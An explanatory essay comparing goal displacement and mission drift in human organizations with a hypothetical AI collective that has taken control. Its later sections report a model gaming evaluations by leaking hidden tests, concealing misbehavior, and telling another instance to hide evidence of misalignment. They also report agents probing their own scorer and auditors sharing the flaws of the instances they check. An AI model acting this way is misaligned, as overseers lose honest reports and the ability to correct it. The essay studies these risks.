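# Goal displacement and mission drift in human organizations as an analogy for AI collectives

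## What are goal displacement, mission drift and an AI collective?

Goal displacement happens when an organization stops pursuing its stated goal and instead pursues something that was meant to serve it, such as a rule, a measure or its own survival. Mission drift is a broader term for any gradual shift in an organization's actual priorities away from its founding purpose. Sociologists have studied such changes for over a century in political parties, unions, charities, hospitals and government bureaus. An AI collective is a large group of AI programs that work together and keep common records. If one ever seized control and answered to nobody, would it keep pursuing its original aims or undergo similar changes?

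In the 1960s, almost all American agencies for the blind endorsed the goal of making blind people independent. The sociologist Robert Scott, in *The Making of Blind Men* (1969), drew on interviews with their staff, administrators, trustees and clients, and found that most of them in practice trained blind people to depend on the agencies. One agency's cafeteria cut up the food beforehand and put out only spoons. Staff praised clients for trivial achievements. Clients who could work often ended up in a sheltered workshop (a workplace set apart for disabled people), where they learned production methods that few commercial factories used.

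Scott found the reasons largely in the agencies' circumstances. Private agencies depended on donations from a public that was generous but uneasy about meeting blind people in daily life. The agencies that tried to return their clients to the community had the worst money troubles. Agencies also competed for the clients who appealed to donors, chiefly children and employable adults. Nine agencies in New York City offered social and educational services to an estimated 1,850 blind children, so an agency that let a suitable client go could not count on finding another. A minority of workers had no formal training but held many of the key posts. They could not have found equal pay or standing elsewhere, so they depended on their agency's survival.

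Scott had no hard data on how clients fared under either approach. Wesley Sprague, who ran the New York agency that co-sponsored the study, wrote in the foreword that Scott had emphasized the negative for effect, though Sprague also doubted that anyone could flatly deny the pattern.

### Official and operative goals

The sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organization's official goals, which it says it pursues, from its operative goals, which its spending, decisions and daily work show it pursuing. His article on goals in the 1968 encyclopedia entry *Organizations*, by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, illustrates the gap with a general hospital. Control of the hospital passed from trustees to doctors and then to administrators. Over that time its actual policies changed a good deal, while its official statements changed only gradually and did not reflect most of the shift. The hospital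 moved from serving poor Jews towards serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, gave research more weight relative to teaching, and started programs that competed with non-Jewish hospitals, after previously avoiding such competition.

Official goals tend to be vague, which helps people agree on them. Kerr (1975), in an article on reward systems that encourage the wrong behavior, gives the example "All Americans are entitled to health care." Hardly anyone will object to this, because it doesn't say where the money will come from. Operative goals have to specify that, so fewer people agree on them. A vague purpose can also cover several operative goals for decades, because supporters of each can claim the same mission. *The Workshops*, a history from the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), describes how leaders in the field disagreed in the 1920s about whether a workshop should train people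 for jobs in ordinary industry, support itself as a factory, or give occupation to people who could never earn their keep.

This assumes that an organization has a goal to lose, which several theorists have doubted. Richard Cyert and James March made the bluntest objection in 1963. According to *Organizational goals* (Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues, 2018), they held that people have goals but collectivities of people do not. On this view, a firm is a coalition of shareholders, managers, employees and others, and its apparent goal is the outcome of their bargaining. Herbert Simon argued in a 1964 article that decisions have to satisfy a set of constraints at once, and that the set is better called the "goal" than any single constraint in it. In 1973, Petro Georgiou reviewed the difficulties theorists had in understanding organizations through their goals, and wanted a different starting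 point.

Perrow raised a further problem, which matters more for the study of drift. Any end can be a means to a further end, so an observer can call almost any point in the chain the goal. When the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis turned from polio to other diseases, sociologists called this goal succession, the adoption of a new goal after the old one has been reached or has become unattainable. But Perrow pointed out that if the goal had always been to research disease, preserve the foundation, or protect its executives' positions, only the means had changed.

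In *The Concept of Organizational Goal* (1973), Lawrence Mohr found the attempts by Simon and others to do without the concept unconvincing, but agreed with them that an organization has several goals and that researchers must discover them by investigation. He divided them into transitive goals, which concern an effect on the outside world, and reflexive goals, which concern what the organization does for itself. In Scott's agencies, the clients' independence was a transitive goal and the agency's solvency was a reflexive one, and solvency had grown in importance relative to independence. Mohr thought that the social science of his day could establish which operative goals an organization has and how much each one counts. That was optimistic, since 45 years later Kotlar and colleagues still called the measurement of organizational goals a largely unresolved issue.

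Still, Mohr's version is enough to work with. On this version, a claim of drift is a claim about the relative weight a group gives its several goals, judging by its conduct. This doesn't assume a group mind with its own purpose, so we can apply it to a collection of programs without first settling whether the collection "wants" anything.

### Telling drift from its neighbors

Robert Merton made goal displacement a central concept in 1940, using it to describe officials who treat procedures as ends in themselves. Robert Michels had already described something similar among the leaders of socialist parties. People have since applied the term to many other disappointing outcomes, some of which have little to do with goals.

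Mission drift differs from a deliberate change of purpose, and the early workshops for the blind went through both. They took in trainees for two or three years and housed them nearby because public transport was poor. When the training ended, many trainees had lost their ties to home and had nowhere to go but the county poor farm, so the workshops often let them stay. Robert Irwin, quoted by AFB, wrote that after some years it was hard to say whether such a place was a school, a working home or a refuge for the aged. Nobody had chosen that outcome. Reformers then made a deliberate change by setting up day workshops without lodging, which they did openly and for stated reasons.

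Plain failure can also be mistaken for goal displacement. An organization can keep pursuing its original goal and do it badly. A 1908 survey of 16 workshops found 583 blind workers sharing $102,500 in annual wages, a little over $3 a week each. That was too little to live on, but nobody expected the workshops to pay a living wage, and the agency usually gave a small supplement to workers whose families could not cover the shortfall. Perrow suspected that in many supposed cases of goal displacement, the organization had used clumsy or outdated means, or the researcher had applied an unrealistic standard. He added that many organizations would fall into disorder if every employee felt free to drop the rules and interpret the goal alone.

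Decoupling, a lasting gap between formal policy and actual practice, is the related concept hardest to separate from goal displacement and mission drift. The idea goes back to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". An organization gains legitimacy by adopting the policies that outsiders expect, but lets its daily work follow practical needs. Later researchers added that decoupling may serve powerful leaders, or let managers avoid policies they dislike. A decoupled organization may never have practiced what it professed, in which case no drift or displacement has occurred. Scott's findings could be read this way, because he studied a single point in time and so could not show whether the gap opened later or was there from the start.

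So a finding of drift needs three things:

1. A baseline: evidence of what the organization was for, and preferably of what it did, at some early date.
2. An observable priority at a later date, such as where the money goes, whom the organization serves, or which aim gives way when two conflict.
3. A reason to think that the founders would have rejected the change if someone had shown it to them at the start.

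The workshops have a rough baseline. Samuel Gridley Howe opened the first one in 1840 at the school now known as Perkins. He expected it to lose money at first and declared it "wholly for the benefit of the individuals who work in it". Scott describes later agencies that held on to clients because clients justified the budget. Howe would surely have objected, since this put the budget ahead of the clients. But he did not found most of the agencies Scott studied, so the comparison shows a change in the field better than a change in any one agency. The change at Perrow's hospital is clear, but it is doubtful that the hospital meets the third condition, because its founders might have been glad to see gentile patients.

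The third condition will always be the hardest to verify, because it depends on the opinions of people who have usually died and may have disagreed with one another. Without it, though, every adaptation to new circumstances would count as drift.

### What an AI collective is

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of learned numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anyone who has the weights can run many copies of the model at once, and each running copy is called an instance. Instances of the same model have identical weights but different contexts. An instance's context is the text available to it as it works, including its instructions, the documents it has opened, the results of its earlier steps, and messages from other instances. Instances can also differ by chance, because a model's choice of words usually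 involves some randomness.

A developer or another instance gives each instance its role through written instructions, or a prompt, so the same weights can serve as planner in one instance and auditor in another. Human organizations assign goals in a similar way. *Structuring the situation*, an article on how goals direct decisions in organizations, starts from the observation that organizational goals are assigned to individuals rather than adopted voluntarily. But unlike an instance, which has only its weights and context, a human employee also has a past, a family and a salary to consider.

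An AI collective is many running instances of one or a few models that work together and influence one another. When an instance's run ends, its context is lost unless something has saved it. The files, message boards and code that instances write and later instances read form a shared memory that lasts beyond each run. Through this memory, a collective's behavior can change while its models' weights stay the same. Suppose an instance under time pressure skips a slow safety check and leaves a note that the check rarely finds anything. A later instance reads the note and skips the check as well, and a third makes skipping it part of the standard procedure. An instance that starts work the next month finds the rule but no record of the time pressure that led to it. The collective now skips a check that a fresh copy with only the original instructions might never have skipped.

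The comparison with human organizations therefore mainly concerns a collective whose weights stay fixed while its records, roles and practices change. Further training, especially on the collective's own output, would be another source of change because it would alter the weights.

Fixed weights also make the test of drift easier to apply to an AI collective than to a human organization. The baseline is the founding instructions and what the first instances did under them. To estimate the founders' opinion, anyone with the weights can start a new instance, give it the founding instructions but none of the accumulated records, and ask whether it accepts the collective's present conduct. This instance would be close to one of the collective's first members, whereas Howe can no longer be consulted. The answer would not be conclusive, because a model's replies vary with the wording of the question,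 and whoever selects the facts for the new instance can bias the result. The humans who first gave the instructions might also judge differently from the model.

### Why control matters, and which human causes carry over

When a human organization strays from its goals, a court, a legislature, a rival or its own donors may push it back. A collective that had taken control would face no outsider able to correct it, so whether its original aims lasted would depend on causes within it. It would not necessarily drift, and there is an argument that institutions run by AI could be extremely stable. Outsiders can also cause drift. Scott's agencies came to encourage dependence partly because donors and neighbors preferred it, and a collective without donors would not face that pressure from them.

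A resemblance between a human organization and an AI collective proves little. Both may have planners, reviewers and written procedures, but what corrupted the organization may still be unable to operate in the collective. A human cause carries over only if the collective has the parts that the cause depends on. Even then, the cause is only possible there, and we need evidence about AI systems to tell how strongly it acts. Without those parts, the same outcome could still come about in another way, but the human evidence no longer supports predicting it.

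Scott's three pressures mostly fail this test for a collective in control, because fund-raising requires donors, competition for clients requires rivals, and a career at stake requires someone with a livelihood to lose. A smaller episode that Scott recorded does better on it. A large agency had asked its staff to write down what they believed, and the resulting statement explained that blind people had certain needs and that the agency had therefore set up certain programs. Next to the need of newly blinded people to regain confidence in themselves, someone had pencilled "We don't believe this anymore." Scott learned that the benefactor of the program for this need had withdrawn support. The program had ended, and the agency no longer recognized the need that had justified it.

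The withdrawal required a benefactor, but the underlying habit of inferring an organization's purpose from what it already does requires only an existing practice, a request to explain it, and a document that later readers mistake for the original reason. An AI collective with a shared memory could have all three.

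## How do rules and measures come to replace the goal they serve?

Officials can lose touch with the reason for a rule while they apply it every day, much as the agency in Scott's episode forgot why it had once run a program. Robert Merton explained how this happens in a 1940 essay, which he reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957).

Merton began with a strength of bureaucracies, which is that their staff act predictably. In an office that handles thousands of cases, each official needs to be able to rely on what the others will do. Written rules make this possible, but only if officials follow them, so the organization has to instill discipline. Merton thought discipline works only when strong feelings support it, such as devotion to duty and a keen sense of the limits of one's authority. To be safe, the organization instills more of these feelings than the work requires.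 He compared the surplus to the extra strength an engineer designs into a bridge.

As a side effect, the surplus leads officials to transfer their feelings from the organization's aims to the particular conduct that the rules demand. They come to value a rule for itself, though they first followed it for its results. When a case comes up that the rule's makers did not foresee, officials apply the rule anyway and defeat its purpose. So the qualities that make the office efficient in general make it inefficient in special cases. Its members seldom see this fully, because the rules mean too much to them.

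Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau held that he had broken his residence by leaving the country with Byrd's expedition, though he had traveled on a ship under the American flag and stayed at Little America, in a region to which the United States had a claim. The bureau would not treat Little America as American soil because that would have meant taking a position on an international question.

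The bureau may have been right, since a naturalization office that settled territorial claims on its own would probably be worse. Merton also gave no count of such cases. He described a plausible sequence of steps and illustrated it, but did not show how often the full sequence occurs.

Some parts of Merton's explanation would not apply to copies of an AI model. Merton traced officials' attachment to rules partly to their careers, because promotion by seniority, pensions and rising salaries all favor the person who never breaks a rule. An instance that ends with its task has no career to protect. Instances would still need to be predictable, since those working in parallel rely on one another's output, and they would still meet cases that nobody foresaw. It is less clear that they would become attached to rules. Training models to follow instructions might produce something that works like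 Merton's surplus discipline. However, in most of the misconduct that evaluators reported in 2026, models got around restrictions to finish a task.

An instance could also follow an outdated rule without being attached to it, as with the skipped safety check, where the shared memory kept the rule but not the reason for it. This would look the same from outside, but someone could correct the instance by telling it the reason, whereas Merton's official might already know the reason and still insist on the form.

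Merton also observed that a dissatisfied customer of a private firm can take his business elsewhere, and the firm notices, while the client of a public office has nowhere else to go. People living under a ruling AI collective would have no alternative either, so a rule that had stopped serving them could last a long time.

### Goals that nobody can observe

Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, connected the danger of displacement with intangible goals. A highway department can count the miles of road it has resurfaced, but a church can't count the souls it has saved, only its members, its buildings and the money in the collection plate. If its leaders start to give most of their attention to buildings, nobody can prove that fewer souls are saved. Staff who want to know whether they are doing well will also look at whatever they can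 see. The agencies for the blind had this difficulty with the goal of making clients independent. A worker could fill a place in the workshop within a week, but it might take years to find out whether a client had become independent, and colleagues could still disagree about what the word meant.

In public administration, an agency's outputs are the things it produces, such as inspections or solved criminal cases. Its outcomes are the effects those outputs are supposed to have on society, such as a cleaner environment. Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, argued that because outcomes are hard to judge, others tend to evaluate agencies by their outputs. This gives officials an incentive to maximize outputs, even when that isn't the best way to achieve the outcomes.

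In *Measure Less, Succeed More*, Barnett and Cahill (2007) warned managers against the obvious response of trying to measure the intangible thing itself. They argued that some assets, including reputation, are truly intangible, and that attaching tangible measures to them strains the organization and damages the asset.

Goal displacement matters more for an AI collective when its founding instructions are open-ended. An instruction to keep a reservoir above a certain line leaves little room for displacement, but a collective with broad powers would more likely have an aim such as "Act in the interest of humanity," which leaves a great deal.

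### What happens when someone keeps count

In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), Peter Blau describes a state employment agency where supervisors judged interviewers by the number of interviews they held. The interviewers held as many as they could and spent little time finding jobs for the people they interviewed. When the agency also began to count referrals and placements, interviewers turned their attention back to finding jobs, but some hid openings from their colleagues so that they could fill them with their own clients.

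In 1956, V. F. Ridgway reviewed Blau's case and others, and asked whether a better set of measures would solve the problem. With a single measure, people neglect whatever it leaves out. With several measures, they have to guess which one matters most. A composite score, which combines several measures with fixed weights, ends the guessing, but people then divide their effort according to the weights. Ridgway concluded that all three can harm an organization's overall performance.

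In a 1975 article, Steven Kerr argued that managers often reward one kind of behavior while hoping for another. For example, if an orphanage's budget and prestige depend on how many children live there, its director has a reason to make adoption difficult. Kerr also noted that American soldiers in the Second World War could go home when they had won, so their personal goal matched the army's. In Vietnam, soldiers went home when their tours of duty ended, regardless of how the war was going.

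Two general statements of the problem, Campbell's law and Goodhart's law, date from the same decade. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, held that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. People now usually quote his law in a later form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

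Campbell's law and Goodhart's law overlap, but Campbell had corruption in mind, while Goodhart's law can hold even when everyone is honest. It requires only that people respond to the target, because their response changes the conditions that made the measure informative. An AI collective would therefore not be protected from Goodhart's law just because its instances never lied.

### Why a partial score can be worse than none

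In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. If pay depends on the measured work, the worker earns more per hour by doing it than by doing the rest, so the worker shifts time towards it, and shifts more when the bonus is larger. An employer who cares about the unmeasured work may therefore do better with a small bonus or a fixed wage, even though a large bonus would get more of the measured work done.

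The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from their article. A worker divides 10 hours between counted work (*m* hours) and uncounted work (*u* hours). The true value of the work is *m* times *u*, so both kinds are necessary. The score is *m* + 0.2*u*, so uncounted work affects it only slightly.

| Counted hours (*m*) | Uncounted hours (*u*) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 0 |
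| 3 | 7 | 4.4 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 | 6.8 | 24 |
| 8 | 2 | 8.4 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |

Splitting the 10 hours evenly gives the highest value, 25, and a score of 6. Spending all 10 hours on counted work raises the score to its maximum, 10, but reduces the value to zero.

From the top of the table down to the even split, the score and the true value rise together. A manager who had seen only that range would have good evidence that the score works. Past the even split, every hour the worker moves to counted work adds 0.8 to the score. The first of those hours lowers the true value by only 1 unit and the last lowers it by 9, so the damage is hard to notice while it would still be easy to undo.

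Improving the score may not help. If uncounted work added 0.9 per hour to the score instead of 0.2, a worker who cared only about the score would still put all 10 hours into counted work. Above 1, the worker would put all 10 hours into uncounted work, and the value would again be zero. Both kinds would have to add exactly the same amount per hour for the worker to have no reason to avoid the even split.

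But most workers care about more than the score. If a unit of true value is worth 0.4 of a score point to the worker, the best choice is 6 counted hours, and almost no value is lost. If it is worth only 0.1 of a point, the best choice is 9 counted hours, and the value falls to 9. The same bad measure can therefore do almost no harm or a great deal of it, depending on how much the worker still cares about the goal. How much an AI instance still cares about the goal is therefore what we would most like to know about it.

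### Evidence from schools

Schools are a good place to look for these effects because education is a fairly intangible goal, test scores are an obvious proxy for it, and other records sometimes show whether a gain in scores was real.

Bohte and Meier studied school districts in Texas, which could raise their pass rates on standardized exams by exempting students who were likely to fail. They treated liberal use of exemptions as a form of cheating and found that it was associated with scarce resources and extreme task demands. This is only an association, and a district with a harder task may also have more students who genuinely qualify for exemption.

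*Accountability Texas-style*, a study of one large urban Texas district, partly resolves that doubt. Elementary schools there disproportionately kept low-achieving students out of the high-stakes state test through special education exemptions, language exemptions and missing scores. The gains on that test did not appear on the low-stakes Stanford Achievement Test. If the students had learned more, scores should have risen on both tests.

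Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for outright fraud by teachers and administrators in Chicago. Their data covered over 40,000 classroom-years between 1993 and 2000 and included each student's answer to every question on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. They looked for classes whose scores jumped in one year and then gained unusually little, or fell, in the next, and for improbable patterns in the answers, such as a long block of identical ones. In most of the data, the two signs were largely unrelated, but big swings in scores were much more common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in 4 or 5 percent of classrooms a year.

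The true figure is probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt themselves changed six answers for half of the students in a class, their method detected the tampering less than 60 percent of the time. But it wrongly flagged simulated good teachers who produced similar gains in only 2 percent of cases.

In spring 2002 the school system let researchers check their method for detecting cheating by retesting over 100 classrooms under conditions that ruled it out. The classes most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous spring, about twice the city average. On the retest a few weeks later, their gain fell to 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but no suspicious answers had gained 20.6 points on the original test and 21.1 on the retest.

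Jacob and Levitt also examined how cheating changed when the stakes rose. Before 1996, the scores were used mainly to show teachers and parents how a child was doing. The school system then began to put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its students met national norms in reading, and to hold back students in some grades who missed a minimum score. In classes well below the average, suspected cheating on a given test rose by 0.43 percentage points under one policy and 0.65 under the other, both large increases from a base rate of 1.1 percent. Stronger classes, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change. The probation policy allowed the system to close a failing school and dismiss or reassign its staff, but it took none of these steps at any elementary school on probation in those years, so the threat seems to have been enough.

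Cheating was also more common in classes where more of the students' scores counted toward the official figures. Teachers who cheated were less likely to alter the answer sheets of students whose scores did not count.

Test pressure could also work as intended. An article in Education Next followed Texas students into adulthood. Pressure on schools at risk of a low rating seems to have helped their students, who earned more math credits, were more likely to finish a four-year college, and had higher earnings at 25. Higher-performing schools that were trying for a favorable rating mainly found ways to exempt their low-scoring students, who were later less likely to have finished college and earned less. So the same state rating system can direct effort well in one school and badly in another. Perhaps the weakest schools had too many low scorers to exempt and had to teach them instead.

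*Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of elementary schools in Georgia, found that explanations focused on individual teachers couldn't adequately explain cheating, especially large outbreaks. Those tended to occur when the decision to break the rules moved up to higher levels of the school bureaucracy. This is more worrying than cheating by individual teachers for any organization that relies on its upper levels to check the lower ones.

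### What would play these parts among copies?

Goal displacement in the school cases required a goal that is hard to observe, a number that stands in for it, and some consequence that depends on the number. An AI collective with a broad aim would have a goal that is hard to observe, and it would probably create a number to stand in for it. The consequences are harder to identify, since AI instances have no wages or jobs at stake.

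A score can displace a goal even when no one is trying to score well. Suppose an AI collective keeps a file of recommended methods and lists the best-scoring method first. One instance skips a step that the score does not cover, finishes more work, and gets the best score. The file then lists its method first, and later instances adopt it in good faith. After enough rounds, the file contains mostly methods that score well, whether or not they serve the goal. This can happen even if every instance sincerely cares about the original goal, because it requires only a shared memory and a habit of keeping what scores well.

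The second possibility is that training has already disposed instances to pursue scores. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. If an attempt exploits a flaw in the grader, training strengthens the exploit just as it would strengthen a correct solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model that has learned it may keep looking for ways around tests after training ends.

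In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported evidence of such behavior in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tests models on software tasks and counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

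The cheating made the measurement almost useless:

- If cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's normal practice, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR leaves those attempts out, the estimate is 71 hours, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If they count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours.

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The spread also shows how proxies can fail. METR designed the tasks to measure ability, but the model's exploits made passing a task unreliable evidence of being able to do it, much as altered answer sheets made test scores unreliable in Chicago.

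This evidence has limits. METR noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR wrote that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. The tasks were also tests, and a model may behave differently at work.

OpenAI's own figures come closer to ordinary use. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI had the model respond to real coding tasks from its employees. In about 1 task in 400, the model did something a reasonable user would probably not have expected and would have strongly objected to, such as inventing research results or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI attributed this to the model's eagerness to complete the task and its loose reading of what users had allowed. The rate is low and covers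 more than gaming scores, but in a collective that carried out a million tasks a day, it would still mean about 2,500 such actions.

OpenAI's explanation suggests that the model may take "finish the task" to mean "reach the state that counts as finished", and isn't necessarily aiming for a score. The difference would be small for the people affected, but it matters more for studying drift. The collective's first instances would already have this disposition, so it would be part of the baseline, and only its spread through the shared memory would count as drift.

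### Would a collective without an outside grader still need measures?

All of this evidence comes from settings where someone else evaluates the work. The Chicago teachers, for example, altered answer sheets because officials above them read the results. A collective in control would set its own measures, and it might seem to have no outside evaluator to impress.

The test was also used for more than impressing others. Before 1996, Chicago used the same scores to find out how its children were doing, and a ruling collective would also need to find out how its work was going. An instance can read only a limited amount of text at once, so one that directs thousands of others has to rely on summaries of their work. Many aims also take years to show results, but decisions about what to do next cannot wait that long. Identical weights would not help, because the director would still lack information.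 Dividing up the work would also give each part a narrower target than the whole.

Suppose a collective runs a country's water supply, and its founding instructions call for safe and reliable water. A planning instance sensibly starts to track how many leaks each district repairs in a week, and it sends more machinery and instances to the districts with the best figures. Instances in those districts notice that small leaks near the surface are quick to fix, and they write this down for others. They postpone replacing the old mains, which takes months. The planner's reports look excellent until a main bursts. The collective has neglected the reliability of the water supply even though no outside grader was involved and no instance lied.

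The planner could have avoided this by never acting on the figures, but then it would have had no reason to keep them. Any measure used to direct resources rewards whatever raises it, so the collective itself would have created the incentive that school authorities created in Texas and Chicago. If Bohte and Meier's finding carries over, it suggests that trouble would start among instances with too few resources for a very hard task.

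One reply is that a capable system would notice the gap between the measure and the goal and correct it. This is worth taking seriously because a collective would have some advantages over a school district. Its members would have no jobs to lose by reporting bad news. It could show random samples of finished work to fresh instances that had only the founding instructions, and do so thousands of times a day, whereas Chicago retested about a hundred classrooms once. Jacob and Levitt thought that proper safeguards could greatly reduce the kind of cheating they studied, at fairly low cost. In the water example, an inspector with a map of the old mains would probably catch the problem before the mains burst.

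Someone who notices a gap in a measure may not try to close it. A teacher who changed a child's answers knew that the child had not learned the material, so more insight would not have helped. METR saw substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment, and the model cheated anyway. METR also observed that it concealed misbehavior, which is hard to explain if the model had no idea that anyone would object. A more capable system can find more of the gaps in a measure, but whether it reports or uses them depends on its dispositions. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents put considerable effort into studying how their own scorer worked, for purposes other than repairing it.

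Auditors also need something closer to the goal than the measure they are auditing. Chicago could show that some gains were false because it had a controlled retest. But the retest was still a test, and nobody had a direct measure of education to compare it with. For the most intangible aims, an auditor may have only another proxy. Blocking one way of gaming a measure can also shift effort to another. Jacob and Levitt cited research showing that schools fed students more calories on test days and were especially likely to suspend disruptive students during the testing period. They doubted that anyone could anticipate all the ways of gaming a system.

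The auditors would be instances too, so they might fail in the same places as the instances they audit. If one copy accepts a flawed argument that a step is unnecessary, another may well accept it for the same reason. An auditor may also receive messages from the instances it checks. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment (the model acting against its developers' intentions). The Georgia study suggests that this risk is greatest when the instances that run the audits are under the pressure too.

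Researchers could test the reply by giving a group of instances a goal whose true outcome only the researchers can observe, then letting the group choose its own measures and divide its own resources over many rounds. If capable systems correct their own measures, the gap between measured and true performance should shrink as the models improve, and stay small even when the group is short of resources. The nearest existing evidence concerns single models, and it isn't encouraging. According to Transformer, GPT-5.6 Sol circumvented restrictions, took disapproved actions and lied to users far more often than GPT-5.5, its less capable predecessor.

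## Do local tasks and incentives pull the parts away from the whole?

In the water example, the districts neglected the old mains because the planner rewarded a misleading number. Departments can also work against the rest of their organization when nobody keeps score. Suppose a factory's buyer keeps ordering cheap steel that wears out the machines. He may ignore the damage because his bonus depends on how much he saves. Or he may care a great deal about the factory but not realize the steel is causing damage, because only the machinists see it.

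A new bonus scheme would help only with the buyer who doesn't care. The buyer who doesn't know needs to visit the workshop, though people tend to blame "bad incentives" in either case. The difference matters for an AI collective because copying may remove conflicts of interest but still leave every copy with a partial view.

### Members who want something else

People need a reason to join an organization and stay in it. James March and Herbert Simon argued in *Organizations* (1958) that an organization survives as long as it can offer its members more than it asks of them. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, bureaucracies and clans*, objected that this doesn't explain how an organization can give its members more than they put in.

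In 1961, Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson sorted the incentives that organizations offer into material, solidary and purposive ones. Material incentives are money and things worth money. Solidary incentives come from belonging to the group, and include friendship, status and fun. Purposive incentives come from the group's stated aims, so a member of a temperance league feels rewarded when a saloon closes.

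Clark and Wilson thought an organization's mix of incentives affects how easily it can change its aims. People who work for wages will mostly accept a new product. Members of a social club don't much mind which charity it supports, as long as the choice doesn't start arguments. People who joined for a cause may fight a change of aims, or leave.

Each of these incentives can also pull members away from the common goal. Workers at Scott's agencies who could not have earned as much elsewhere had a material reason to keep their agency going. Someone who values pleasant company may keep quiet about a failing program. Even members who care only about the purpose may disagree over what it requires, as the leaders of the workshops for the blind did in the 1920s.

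Little of this would apply to an AI instance. A collective can start an instance whenever it needs one, so it doesn't have to attract members or keep them happy. Training may still have given instances something like a purposive motive. If so, Clark and Wilson's theory implies that the instances would resist an open proposal to change the collective's aims more than a company's employees would, though they couldn't resist a change they didn't notice.

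### Members who see only their part

March and Simon also explained how people in a unit can neglect the organization's larger goal without being selfish. An organization breaks its goal into subgoals and gives each one to a unit. The members of a unit then tend to judge every proposal by their own subgoal, even when it conflicts with the larger goal. March and Simon gave three reasons. People notice what fits the problem they are already working on, and they talk mostly to colleagues in the same unit, who confirm their view. The division of labor also determines what information reaches them.

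Organizations divide work partly to narrow each person's view. *Attention and Organizations* (Jonaityte and Warglien) explains that they make tasks less dependent on one another so that each person has fewer things to attend to. A salesman, for example, would sell very little if he had to consider furnace maintenance before every call.

Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams, shows how a partial view can grow into a conflict of interest. March and Simon used it to describe a feedback loop. Leaders can't decide everything, so they delegate. Delegation gives people useful specialized skills, but it also creates departments whose members depend on the department's success. Specialists are expensive to replace or move, so they stay, and their department's subgoal comes to matter more to them than its contribution to the whole organization.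 Disputes between departments then start to shape decisions. Results fall short of the organization's goals, and leaders respond by delegating more.

In an AI collective, the middle of this loop would be weak. An instance can move from purchasing to sales as soon as it gets new instructions, and its prospects don't depend on its department's growth. A department's files and tools would still become more specialized over time, and each new instance assigned there would start from them.

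In the best-known experiment on departmental views, from the same year as March and Simon's book, DeWitt Dearborn and Simon asked 23 middle managers to read a long case about a steel company and name the problem that a new president should deal with first. According to *I'll See It When I Believe It*, 83 percent of the sales managers (5 of 6) put sales first, against 29 percent of the others (5 of 17). The case was about someone else's company, so it is hard to see what a sales manager could have gained by naming sales.

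Later studies make the result look less general. *Selectivity and selective perception*, which recorded managers' full work histories, did not find that they processed information narrowly. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, found that the areas top executives had worked in did not affect which changes they perceived in their organizations' environments. Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, traced the disagreement between two of the earlier studies to their procedures. Managers took a broader view when the researchers encouraged them to name more problems. Dearborn and Simon had asked for the most urgent one, so part of the effect they found may have come from the question.

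Starbuck and Milliken (1988) cited several studies in which executives of the same organization disagreed about what it was like. One executive may filter out the information that another receives. Starbuck and Milliken did not think this was always harmful, since people can work together effectively even when they describe their shared situation quite differently.

Dearborn and Simon gave every manager the same text, so the differences in how they read it came from the managers themselves. Fresh copies of a model have the same weights, so given the same text and instructions, they should read it in much the same way, apart from chance. A role prompt might affect a copy somewhat as ten years in sales affects a manager, but the collective could change the prompt and ask again. It would be harder to correct for information that never reaches an instance.

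### Would a firm of copies have a principal-agent problem?

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when someone (the principal) relies on another person (the agent) who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, written with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel claims that a company staffed by AI copies would not have this problem among its employees. He imagines a Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace 30,000 middle managers, check every change to the code and answer every customer. Every copy would work only for the company's bottom line and have the judgment to decide what matters most.

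Patel says he is 25 percent sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He makes one large exception for outside shareholders, who would have a worse principal-agent problem than today because the AI managers would know everything and the shareholders almost nothing. People living under a ruling collective would be in a similar position.

Patel is probably right that copying would remove many conflicts of interest within the firm. But whether copies agree depends on whether their goals refer to themselves. A thousand copies of an ambitious manager might compete for the same promotion, because each would want it for itself. If they all wanted the river to be clean, they would have nothing to fight over.

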